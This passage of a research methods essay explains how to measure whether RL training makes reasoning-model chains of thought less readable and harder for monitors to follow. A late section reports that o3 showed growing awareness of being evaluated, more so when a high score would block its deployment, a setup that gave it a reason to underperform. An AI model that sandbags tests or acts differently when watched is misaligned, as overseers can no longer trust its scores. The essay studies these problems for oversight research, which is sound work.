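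Before scoring any traces, they should check that the server reproduces the published accuracy of the starting model and, if one exists, the final model. This check has to use the standard version of a test. Jose's version of GPQA-Diamond has no answer choices, so its results aren't comparable with published scores. The full GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and at 77% accuracy a single pass has a standard error of about 3 points, which could hide a fault that lowers accuracy by several points. Ten passes reduce the error from sampling to less than 1 point.

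A server can pass this check and still garble some traces. If a fault affects 2% of traces and changes half of those from correct to incorrect, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point. Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed its serving faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters. Researchers studying readability can also generate some traces from each checkpoint on a second, independently configured server. If the same checkpoint is readable on one server and garbled on the other, the problem is in the serving setup.

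Researchers should sample every checkpoint at several temperatures, such as 0.6, 1.0 and the one used in training, and decide beforehand which temperature will give the main result. A decline in readability at every temperature would be stronger evidence that reinforcement learning caused it than a decline only at 1.0, where the model samples unlikely words more often than at 0.6.

Each saved trace should include the provider, software version, precision, sampling settings, template and length limit. Jose's log recorded which provider answered each request, so nostalgebraist could link the results to Targon. Another of Jose's R1 runs recorded no providers, so nobody can check it the same way.

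For each checkpoint, the study should also report how many traces were complete, truncated, empty or stuck in a loop. If the server truncated 2% of the traces from early checkpoints and 15% of those from late ones, the researchers should raise the length limit and sample every checkpoint again before comparing readability.

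## Scoring readability with a measure that stays valid

Even when every checkpoint has answered the same questions on the same server, the scoring can create or hide a trend. Two traces that a person finds equally easy to follow should get the same score on average, whichever checkpoint wrote them. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. For a readability score it means

average score for a given readability at a given checkpoint = average score for that readability at any checkpoint

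RL can make a readability measure invalid by changing how a model writes without making the text harder to follow. The word "wait" became two and a half times as common in the released Olmo run, and DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages. If a measure penalises such habits, their spread during training will look like a loss of readability. A measure that penalises hesitation would also have shown a false improvement in the run that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, where "wait" became rarer.

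Each of the main measures misses some changes and exaggerates others.

| Measure | What it computes | Changes it misses | Harmless changes it can count as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's overall score | one rating for the whole trace | ordinary words with new meanings | hedging, backtracking, other languages |
| Legibility (DeepMind) | whether the user can follow the text | missing steps | other languages |
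| Coverage (DeepMind) | whether the necessary steps are present | nonsense around complete steps | leaving out obvious steps |
| Rate of unusual words | word frequency relative to web text | ordinary words with new meanings | technical vocabulary |
| Share of non-Latin script | characters outside the Latin alphabet | garbled English | Greek symbols, clear Chinese |
| Perplexity | how unpredictable a fixed model finds the text | repetition | unfamiliar names and notation |
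| Transfer utility | how often a weaker model solves the problem from part of the trace | nonsense that the weaker model can ignore | terser writing |

### What an LLM judge penalises

Jose's study relied on a single illegibility score from GPT-4o. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, the April 2026 post whose R1 rerun produced almost no garbled text, also examines what raises that score. GPT-4o's scores were largely consistent when it rescored Jose's R1 traces. But when several other judge models scored newly generated QwQ traces with the same prompt, their scores differed substantially from one another. Consistency is therefore not enough to make a judge valid, since a judge that always marks down Chinese would also be consistent.

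QwQ often switches to Chinese partway through a trace. The researcher asked GPT-4o-mini to translate the foreign passages in a random sample of QwQ traces with non-Latin characters and check whether they made sense in context. Almost all did. Yet traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score.

To find out why, the researcher used regular expressions, which are text-search patterns. The researcher searched GPT-4o's explanations of its scores for comments about language switching, using phrases such as "non-English" and "language switch", and for comments about confusion, using strings such as "backtrack", "hesitat" and "circular". The researcher also searched QwQ's traces for hedging, such as "wait," and "maybe I". Comments about language switching were more common when a trace contained many Chinese characters, and comments about confusion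 were more common when it contained a lot of hedging. Both kinds of comment were more common at higher illegibility scores, and traces with a lot of hedging were more likely to score high. Repetition showed no such association with scores, in either GPT-4o's explanations or the traces.

The method is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but the patterns match words regardless of context. The pattern for confusion also matches "confusing", which a judge might use to describe either garbled text or a hesitant model. A judge's explanation may also not be the real reason for its score. Only eight traces scored 8 and one scored 9, so the researcher left those out of part of the analysis.

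A bigger problem is that the analysis is correlational. Hard questions might make QwQ hedge, switch languages and write nonsense more often, in which case hedging would correlate with high scores even if the judge ignored it. Longer traces also have more room for all three. The analysis also covers only one model, scored by one judge.

To measure how much language affects the readability score, researchers could translate the Chinese passages into English, leave the rest of each trace alone and have the same judge score both versions. Because the reasoning is the same, any difference would come from the language or from the translator tidying the prose. To estimate the effect of tidying, they could have the translator paraphrase some English passages and see how much the scores change. They could also test the effect of hedging by deleting phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" and scoring the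 traces again.

The most illegible R1 trace from the post's rerun suggests that hesitation does matter. The trace answers a question about a four-step chemical synthesis. R1 finds a plausible product fairly early, then repeatedly reconsiders the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms, writes that it is confused, and returns to the same product. The trace is tiring to read, but it is in ordinary English, and a chemist could see what R1 was doing at each point.

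A judge that penalises hesitation may also penalise useful reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model suspected a mistake in two steps that read almost alike. One had no effect, while in the other the model found a sign error, and the probability of the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. In correct answers from a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode, steps where the model dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to matter.

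LLM judges could not reliably pick out the important steps from the text alone, particularly in traces that ended in a correct answer. So even a valid readability score doesn't show which parts of a trace determined the answer.

Kou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models fine-tuned on another model's traces use hesitation words like "wait" far more than models trained by RL straight from a base model. A judge that penalizes hesitation would tend to rate the fine-tuned models as less readable for that reason alone.

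### Separating legibility from coverage

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ask a judge to score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. Their prompt illustrates the difference with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The traces in the table all come from responses that correctly give the longest side as 5.

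| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Complete derivation in German, for an English question | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last calculation, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The numbers appear as shapes in clouds | 2 | 2 |
| Complete derivation, then mistaken second thoughts | 4 | 4 |

Having two scores helps identify what changed during training. A switch to clear Chinese should lower legibility but not coverage, while skipping steps should do the reverse. Garbling the steps should lower both. Nonsense inserted between intact steps, as in the SPAR team's high-temperature runs, would lower only legibility, just as a switch to clear Chinese would, so a researcher would need a separate measure of language to tell the two apart.

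Emmons and colleagues count a switch of language as illegible because a monitor should flag it as an anomaly. This makes sense for a safety alarm but is less suitable for studying drift, because a model that moves from English to fluent Chinese gets the same score of 0 as one that moves to gibberish.

They tested the measure on damaged traces. They wrote versions of one chemistry solution with increasingly nonsensical language or missing steps, and adjusted the prompt until the scores matched their expectations. Then they altered traces from hard test questions by encoding them, rewriting them in an invented language, swapping words for nonsensical ones, or imitating the odd style that earlier work had found in o3. These changes lowered legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

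These tests show that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detects severe damage. They don't show that it would detect a slight decline or ignore harmless changes in style. The prompt allows confused reasoning to earn full marks for legibility, but the judge still marked some traces down as "repetitive and circular", so telling a judge to ignore a feature doesn't guarantee that it will.

Changing the judge also changed some scores much more than others. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, average legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6% for Qwen3 235B and from 99.2% to 97.8% for DeepSeek-R1. For the other three models it fell by less than 0.2 points. They consider the results similar, and the order of the five models stayed the same. But a team that changed judges halfway through a series of checkpoints could mistake a 3.7-point shift for drift. It couldn't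 correct the error by adding a constant, because the shift depends on how the model writes. Once again, a judge agreed with itself much better than with another judge. Repeating the scoring five times with Flash gave a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points for Qwen3.

The choice of judge matters when training has only a small effect on legibility. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used DeepMind's method with GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. Training for correct answers alone lowered average legibility by 2.1 points compared with the original model, while training for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. This is some evidence for the comparison claim, but the differences are smaller than the shift for Qwen3 235B, so it would be worth having a second judge score the same traces.

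### Counting unusual words and characters

Counting words avoids the need for a judge. Comparing each word's rate in the traces with its rate in web text flags words like "overshadow" in o3's traces, but it also flags words that are normal in worked solutions. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a model's traces with reference answers and finds that words such as "premise" and "explanation" are much more common in the traces, while "boxed", which marks a final answer, is rarer. These differences don't make a trace harder to read. A comparison with web text would similarly flag chemical names. A better reference for a study of drift is the starting model's traces on the same questions, which contain much the same technical vocabulary.

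Word counts also miss familiar words used with new meanings. For example, Sullivan and Koller trained a Llama model by RL on school mathematics, and one of its traces confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. Every word in the trace is ordinary, so word frequencies don't reveal the confusion.

The share of non-Latin script is even easier to calculate and just as easy to misread. It counts Greek letters in a chemistry or physics solution as foreign script, but misses a switch from English to Spanish and most gibberish. For example, one of Jose's garbled R1 traces contains "Yesla wenn's clintones cyclohexene", which is entirely in Latin letters.

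An average over the whole trace also hides where the switching happens. In a 20,000-character trace, a 200-character Chinese passage and 200 isolated symbols each make up 1% of the text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* deals with this by hand-labelling the language of each sentence in about 150 traces per condition. A readability study could do the same and report the number of switches, then check separately whether the foreign sentences make sense.

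### Perplexity under a fixed model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a trace of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p over every token in the trace, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Scoring all checkpoints with one fixed model keeps the calculation the same. Suppose clear text has an average −ln p of 1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If 5% of the tokens become nonsense with a −ln p of 12, the average rises to 1.55 and perplexity to 4.7.

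But repetition can hide a decline in readability by lowering perplexity. If a trace repeats a strange word 50 times, the first occurrence might have a −ln p of 12 and the other 49 only 0.1 each, because the earlier repetitions make the word easy to predict. The passage would then have a perplexity of 1.4, lower than that of clear prose, so it would look more normal. The heavy repetition in the released o3's traces could lower their perplexity in the same way.

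Rare chemical names raise a trace's perplexity under a fixed model without making the trace harder for a chemist to read. If researchers use the model from before reinforcement learning as the fixed model, almost any change in style will raise perplexity, so they will be measuring drift rather than readability. Using several models from different developers makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Perplexity is best used to find unusual passages for a person to read.

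### Testing whether a weaker model can use the trace

Researchers can also test whether a reader can use a trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* introduces a measure called transfer utility. A weaker model receives the question and the first few sentences of a stronger model's trace, continues from there and gives an answer. The test repeats this with three more sentences each time until the weaker model has the whole trace. The main score is the weaker model's average accuracy across all these trace lengths, so a trace scores well if it is useful early on.

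The study collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. The readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Their rankings of the models were similar, and the ranking from a third reader, with 7 billion parameters, was largely the same.

The abstract's statement that traces from the most accurate and most efficient models ranked lowest is true of some models but not in general. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, and came 11th of 12 on average transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, came first, and DeepSeek-R1, close behind it in accuracy, came third. Among the models with the shortest traces, Magistral Small came last, but two Gemma models ranked in the middle. The study reports a correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and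 transfer utility, but the correlation is only about −0.15 if each model's results are averaged over the three tests before the models are ranked.

A second score measures how evenly useful information is spread through a trace. It is computed from the point in each trace at which the weaker model first answers correctly. The score is highest when these points are spread evenly from beginning to end, and low when they cluster. The two scores often rank models differently from each other and from a ranking by how rarely a model backtracks.

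| Model | Transfer utility rank | Evenness rank | Fewest backtracks rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 5 | 4 |

QwQ ranks fourth for transfer utility and last for backtracking, even though illegible traces have been easier to reproduce with it than with any other open model. Its traces may be useful despite some unreadable passages, or those passages may be rare in the traces the study scored, which all ended in correct answers.

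Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the measure a study uses. Emmons and colleagues give GPT-OSS-120B a slightly higher legibility score than DeepSeek-R1, 99.7% to 99.2%, but a later version of R1 scores higher on transfer utility, 57% to 43%. The tests differ, but skipped steps could explain much of the reversal, since R1 also scores higher on DeepMind's coverage measure, 98.1% to 96.7%. GPT-OSS seems to write clear sentences but leave more out. If RL moved a model from R1's style towards that of GPT-OSS, one team could correctly report that its traces had become more readable, and another that they had become less useful.

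Transfer utility is worth measuring for oversight only if it predicts how well a monitor performs. The study therefore had the weaker models judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics traces with a deliberately inserted error, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of traces it flagged that really were wrong. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for trace length, perhaps because a small model can lack the knowledge to check even a clearly written trace. This is a serious limitation for drift studies, many of which use the same science questions.

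A model that learns to state a likely answer early could also score higher on transfer utility without writing more clearly. This seems to have had only a modest effect in the study, where transfer utility had correlations of −0.12 to −0.27 with how late the correct answer first appeared. But RL could change how early the model states an answer during a run, so a study of checkpoints would need to repeat the check.

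Sullivan and Koller use a similar test. Because they hide the question, the reader can't ignore the trace and solve the problem itself. They also count a guess as successful if it matches the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong, so researchers can compare checkpoints without discarding traces that reach wrong answers. Their three readers are post-trained and may themselves have drifted from human language. Sullivan and Koller argue that the readers are unlikely to have drifted in the same direction, so averaging them should help. But averaging won't remove weaknesses that the readers share, and all three are small models with limited mathematical ability.

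### Checking the scores across checkpoints

Before scoring anything, a team should choose its main measure and decide whether to assess readability for human readers, AI monitors or both. It should then remove checkpoint labels and step numbers, shuffle the traces and have the judge score each one separately. Showing the traces in training order might bias the judge toward rating later ones as less readable.

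The judge's version should stay fixed throughout the study. An open model the team runs itself is safest, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. If the team has to use a hosted judge, it can score the same 100 traces, drawn from across the run, at the beginning and end of the study. A shift in those scores would reveal a change in the judge.

Using at least three judges from different developers shows whether the trend depends on the judge. Some judges may be stricter than others, so the team should check whether they all find a similar change from early to late checkpoints, not whether their scores match. The team should report each judge's trend separately, because averaging a rise and a fall would hide the disagreement.

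The team can also test whether a judge is equally sensitive at every checkpoint by inserting the same number of nonsense sentences into early and late traces that people find equally readable. If the score falls by 20 points for the early traces but only 8 for the late ones, the judge is less sensitive to damage in the later style and could miss real drift.

Human raters should score a random sample of traces from every checkpoint, also without knowing which checkpoint each trace came from. They need to know the subject and read the languages that appear in the traces, or they will mistake their own lack of knowledge for poor writing. If the judge's scores fall by 10 points from the first checkpoint to the last while the human scores fall by 2, the other 8 points probably come from the judge.

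The human sample has to be fairly large for this. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 across traces. The 95% interval for a change in the judge's bias between two checkpoints is then about ±6 points with 50 traces per checkpoint and about ±3 with 200, so a team looking for a 5-point decline in readability would need the larger sample.

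Finally, the team should report separate scores for nonsense, language switching, backtracking and missing steps alongside any overall score. These scores also need human checks. In the transfer-utility study, an LLM judge and human annotators ranked traces similarly by amount of backtracking (a correlation of 0.72), but they agreed poorly on the exact number of backtracks (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A team could use such a judge to see whether backtracking is increasing, but shouldn't rely on its count for any one trace.

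## Accounting for trace length

Even a sound measure of readability can produce a misleading trend if trace length changes during training. Longer traces are more likely to contain strange passages and take more effort to read. RL often changes trace length, so researchers have to decide whether to count a loss of readability caused by extra length as an effect of RL.

### Why traces often lengthen during RL

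*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average response to its training questions grew steadily longer over the run. DeepSeek interprets the growth as the model learning to think for longer, check its work and try other approaches.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of this growth may come from the formula used for training. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length:

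weight of each token = advantage of the response / number of tokens in the response

If a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.6 is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.0006. At 10,000 tokens, each gets −0.00006, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. For correct answers, dividing by length favors short ones. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

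To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen base model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version, which they call Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The correction removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards as well as the division by length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length change alone. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

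Other researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, which fits Liu and colleagues' account. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias lengthens responses when accuracy is low and shortens them when accuracy is high. It describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, where correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related algorithm.

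Traces can also lengthen because longer ones are more often right. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a model that has to multiply a string of 1s and −1s. The model has learned from a mixture of long examples, which work through the product one step at a time, and short ones, which give only the answer. After this training, its long responses are correct, and its short ones are guesses that are right half the time.

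Suppose a share p of its responses are long, and each round of RL trains the model on its own correct responses. These consist of p long ones and (1 − p)/2 short ones, so the new share of long responses is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The share of long responses starts at 25% and rises to 40%, 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over five rounds. If long responses have 50 tokens and short ones have 1, the average length grows from 13 tokens to 46. The model still writes the same two kinds of response, but writes the long ones more often.

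How sudden this change looks depends on how researchers sample the traces. In this setting, greedy decoding produces short responses until the share of long ones passes one third, so length would appear to jump. Sampling at temperature 1 would show a gradual rise instead.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama models on school mathematics examples, only a small share of which included worked solutions. But responses kept getting longer after the models had become more accurate than a model fine-tuned on full solutions, and by the end the responses no longer resembled the examples. The theory seems to explain the early growth better than the later growth.

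In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model already solved on every attempt at the start of training. Such questions contribute nothing to a GRPO update, but the responses to them still got longer. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard test problems, with a larger increase on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate on hard questions and then does the same on easy ones.

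Engineers' choices also determine much of the trace length. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with a formula chosen to give long correct responses more influence, and doubled the response limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. When the traces became too long and repetitive, they fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions and switched to a formula that divides by length. On a smaller model, they found that a limit of 32,000 tokens produced much longer responses than one of 16,000 but only slightly more reward. Two models trained with the same amount of RL can therefore have very different trace lengths.

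### Runs in which traces shorten

RL can also make traces shorter, particularly when the starting model already writes long ones. DeepScaleR was made by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Wu and colleagues tested both models on mathematics problems with the same settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Test | Starting model: tokens | Starting model: accuracy | DeepScaleR: tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy |
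|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,483 | 84.0% | 3,102 | 88.9% |
| AMC | 10,316 | 64.1% | 5,538 | 73.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15,498 | 30.0% | 9,430 | 40.3% |

The response limit during training probably explains some of these cases. A response that is cut off before its answer gets no reward, so RL trains the model to finish sooner. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during RL. Some early responses were long and repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) kept easy problems in the training data to encourage brevity. The average length and the share of truncated responses both fell, while accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from about 33% to 70%.

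*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a GRPO run on questions about sound in which responses shrank almost to nothing. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), one type of reward cut traces to about 10 tokens on tasks whose answers a program can't check. A 10-token trace has little room for strange words, so a study that only counted them would report a large improvement in readability.

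Trace length doesn't always change in one direction during training. *GeometryZero* (2025) reports that 7B models trained on geometry problems first wrote longer responses, then shorter ones, then longer ones again. A researcher who compared two checkpoints from such a run could find an increase or a decrease, depending on which two they chose.

### How longer traces imitate a decline

Suppose every 1,000 tokens has a 2% chance of containing an odd passage, at every checkpoint and at every point in a trace. If the passages occur independently, the share of traces with at least one is

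share = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is 0.02 and n is the length in thousands of tokens. The share is 4% for traces of 2,000 tokens and 18% for traces of 10,000. A team that reported the share of traces with odd passages would find that it had more than quadrupled, although a page of the late model's writing is no stranger than a page of the early model's.

With the AIME lengths from the table, the share would fall from 27% for the starting model to 17% for DeepScaleR. The shorter traces would make RL seem to improve readability. On MATH-500, the starting model's share would be 10%, so the choice of test would change the share more than the training would.

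The effect is larger if writing gets worse towards the end of a trace, as Jose found in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, although the server fault probably exaggerated this for R1. His traces were usually 5 to 10 chunks long, with about 5,000 characters per chunk. If the first five chunks of a trace have illegibility scores of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at every checkpoint, a two-chunk trace averages 1.75 and a five-chunk trace averages 3.1. Lengthening traces from two chunks to five through RL would then raise the average score by 1.35, even though the score at each position stays the same.

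A graph of average illegibility by position can be misleading because only long traces have late chunks. Suppose half the questions are easy and produce two-chunk traces that score 2 for illegibility throughout, while the other half are hard and produce five-chunk traces that score 4 throughout. The average is 3 for each of the first two chunks and 4 for the rest, so it rises even though no trace becomes less legible. Comparing each late chunk with the first chunk of the same trace would show no change.

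### How length distorts rates and ratios

Dividing the number of unusual words by trace length removes the advantage that short traces have in a simple count, but it can hide a decline in readability. Suppose a trace from early in training has 20 unusual words in 2,000, and one from late in training has 40 in 8,000. Someone reading the later trace meets twice as many unusual words, but at half the rate (5 per 1,000 words instead of 10).

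Shortening a trace can raise the rate of odd words even as their number falls. If RL cuts an 8,000-word trace with 40 odd words down to 2,000 words with 20, the count halves but the rate doubles. A team that reported only the rate might conclude that the model had begun compressing its reasoning into a private code, when the main change was that the trace had less repetition.

Nonsense at the end of a trace also affects the rate. Some of the SPAR team's models added it after a clear solution. If the solution takes 200 tokens and the nonsense grows from 200 to 600 tokens, the share of nonsense rises from 50% to 75%, even though the solution is just as easy to read.

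Measures of vocabulary are especially sensitive to length. A common one divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, and researchers might use it to detect a model that has begun to repeat itself. This ratio falls as almost any text gets longer, because a writer keeps reusing words such as "the" and "so" and introduces new ones less often. If the number of different words grows with the square root of the length, a 2,000-word trace with 600 different words has a ratio of 0.30, while an 8,000-word trace in the same style has 1,200 different words and a ratio of 0.15, which makes it look half as varied. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the ratio for each stretch of 500 words and averaging the results.

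### Judges that react to length

An LLM judge may mark a trace down for its length, particularly if it is told to assess verbosity, as the judge in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* was. Suppose a judge scores five criteria out of 20 each, and a trace's verbosity score drops from 18 to 8 as it gets longer. Its total falls by 10 points even if the grammar, vocabulary and clarity stay the same. A team can still have the judge assess verbosity, but should record it as a separate score.

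Length can also influence a judge whose prompt doesn't mention it. Tang and colleagues had a judge choose the more comprehensible of two traces for the same problem and told it to look for coherent logic, clear expression and few flaws. Their model beat each of four others across 90 competition problems. On the problems all five models solved, its traces averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as long as the others'. The judge may have preferred them because they were short, because they were better written, or both.

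When DeepSeek trained a reward model to recognize helpful answers, it chose 66,000 pairs of better and worse responses so that the two groups had similar lengths overall. This stopped the reward model from using length to judge which response was better.

Researchers can test how strongly a judge reacts to length by joining two clear traces that each score 90, adding a heading for each question, and having the judge score the result. The writing hasn't changed, so the score should still be about 90. If it falls to 80, the judge is penalizing length. Researchers should also join a clear trace to one with a few garbled sentences, because a judge might overlook the damage in a longer text and give too high a score.

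### Which effect the study is measuring

When training makes traces longer and the extra length makes them harder to read, length is a mediator, and that loss of readability is a real effect of the training. Removing it from the results leaves only the effect that training has on readability other than through length.

The total effect is the change in readability a person would notice when reading whole traces from each checkpoint. It matters most for oversight, because someone checking a model's reasoning has to read all of it. The effect at fixed length or position is the change in how the model writes a comparable stretch of text. It helps explain the total effect and predict whether a length limit would undo it.

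If RL also adds 0.5 to the illegibility score of every chunk in the earlier five-chunk example, the late five-chunk traces average 3.6, while the early two-chunk traces still average 1.75. The total effect is 1.85, of which 1.35 comes from the extra length and 0.5 from the change in writing. Reporting only the 0.5 would greatly understate how much harder the traces had become to read, and reporting only the 1.85 might suggest that every sentence had become much less clear.

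This split assumes that the early checkpoint would have scored 3, 4 and 5 on its third, fourth and fifth chunks, which it never wrote. With real data, researchers can compare only the positions that both checkpoints reach. If a new kind of gibberish appears only after the second chunk, this comparison will miss it.

The total effect also depends on the training recipe, since the formula and the response limit both influence length. To separate length from the amount of RL, researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some with GRPO's division by length and some without. If only the copies with longer traces became less readable, length would be the likely reason. Researchers could also vary the response limit. Xiong and colleagues did this and found lower monitorability under a longer limit. Neither experiment fully isolates length, because changing the formula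 or the limit might also change the model's wording directly.

### Why matching on length can mislead

Traces of the same length from early and late checkpoints usually come from different questions, so comparing them controls for length but not for differences between the questions.

Suppose the early checkpoint writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and 6,000 on hard ones, while the late checkpoint writes 6,000 on easy questions and 15,000 on hard ones. At both checkpoints, the illegibility score is 2 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones. If researchers compare only the 6,000-token traces, they will compare early answers to hard questions with late answers to easy ones. Illegibility will seem to fall from 4 to 2, although it hasn't changed on either type of question. Even if RL had raised illegibility by 1 point on both types, the matched traces would still seem to improve, from 4 to 3.

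If traces shorten, the bias reverses. In Wu and colleagues' results, the starting model averages 5,483 tokens on MATH-500, and DeepScaleR averages 5,538 on the harder AMC problems. Matching traces at about 5,500 tokens would tend to compare the starting model's easier problems with DeepScaleR's harder ones, so DeepScaleR's writing might look worse than it is. Controlling for length in a regression can cause the same error.

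Matching traces on both length and question helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the early checkpoint usually uses 2,000 tokens for a question and the late one usually uses 6,000, an early trace of 6,000 tokens is unusual. The model may have got stuck or repeated itself, which would make the trace both longer and messier. We would then be comparing a bad attempt by the early model with an ordinary attempt by the late one.

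A safer method is to score the first 2,000 tokens of every trace on the same questions, however long the trace is. This avoids comparing bad attempts with ordinary ones, because it doesn't select traces by their final length. But those tokens may contain a whole solution at the early checkpoint and only the first steps at the late one, so researchers should also check what the model is doing in them.

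### Two published checks

OpenAI checked whether trace length could explain why o3 reasoned more about oversight as its capabilities training went on. The check was necessary because the reported measure was the share of samples containing such reasoning, which rises automatically as traces get longer. In the log-falsification scenario, the share rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per sample and per message stayed roughly constant, so longer traces can't account for the increase there.

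Trace length also seems unlikely to explain the rise in o3's remarks about being tested for alignment, from 2% to 20.6% across OpenAI's alignment tests. Under the formula for odd passages, if these remarks occurred at a constant rate per token, traces would have had to become about 11 times longer to produce that rise. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same trace length and rate of remarks in all the tests.

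A comparison of two versions of another scenario supports the same conclusion. In the first, o3 learns that a high score will block its deployment, and in the second, that a low score will. Its mentions of being evaluated increased during training only in the first version, which gave it a reason to underperform. A general increase in trace length would probably have increased these mentions in both. However, these results concern what o3 wrote about and do not show whether its traces became harder to read.

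The other check concerns whether illegible reasoning helps a model reach the right answer. In a comment on Jose's post, the researcher who had tried to reproduce his R1 results described testing this with QwQ. The researcher gave QwQ one of its own complete traces, had it answer the question several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. QwQ answered correctly more often when the trace was more illegible, but this association disappeared after the researcher controlled for trace length. The association therefore doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped.

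The simplest explanation is that longer traces contain more useful reasoning and also tend to get higher illegibility scores, which would make length a confounder in the researcher's comparison. But the comment gives no figures, and GPT-4o's illegibility scores may partly reflect QwQ's use of Chinese. The test also used a single finished model, so it doesn't show how the amount of RL affects length or readability.

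### What to report

A study should first report trace length at each checkpoint, giving the median as well as the average because a few traces that loop endlessly can greatly raise the average. It should report traces with correct and incorrect answers separately, since GRPO may lengthen the incorrect ones more. For base models that keep writing after answering, it should count only the tokens up to the answer.

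It should then report three measures of readability for the same questions at every checkpoint:

- The whole-trace result, such as the average score or the share of traces with at least one odd passage. This estimates the total effect.
- The number of odd passages per 1,000 tokens. Researchers should say whether they pooled all the tokens or averaged the rates of individual traces. If a 1,000-token trace has 10 odd passages and a 9,000-token trace has none, the pooled rate is 1 per 1,000 and the average rate is 5.
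- The score for each block of, say, 2,000 tokens, with the number of traces that reach it. The judge should see the text before each block, so that it doesn't mark the block down for starting in the middle of an argument.

Together these measures show where a decline comes from. In the table, "position" means the same block on the same questions.

| Share of traces with an odd passage | Odd passages per 1,000 tokens | Odd passages at fixed position | Likely explanation |
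|---|---|---|---|
| rises | flat | flat | more text of the same quality |
| rises | rises | flat | more text in the later, messier part of the trace |
| rises | falls | flat | more text, with fewer odd passages in the added part |
| rises | rises | rises | less readable writing at the same point in the trace |

The fixed-position results are least informative when early traces are short, because they leave out the blocks that only late traces reach. If 95% of early traces end before 4,000 tokens, researchers should base the comparison on the first two blocks and describe the later ones separately.

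## Comparing models of different sizes and families

Most public evidence about readability comes from comparing finished models, such as R1 with QwQ, or GPT-5 with one of its successors. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, but anyone can query a finished model. Finished models have also had far more RL than most outside researchers can afford, so an effect that requires a large amount of RL might appear only in them.

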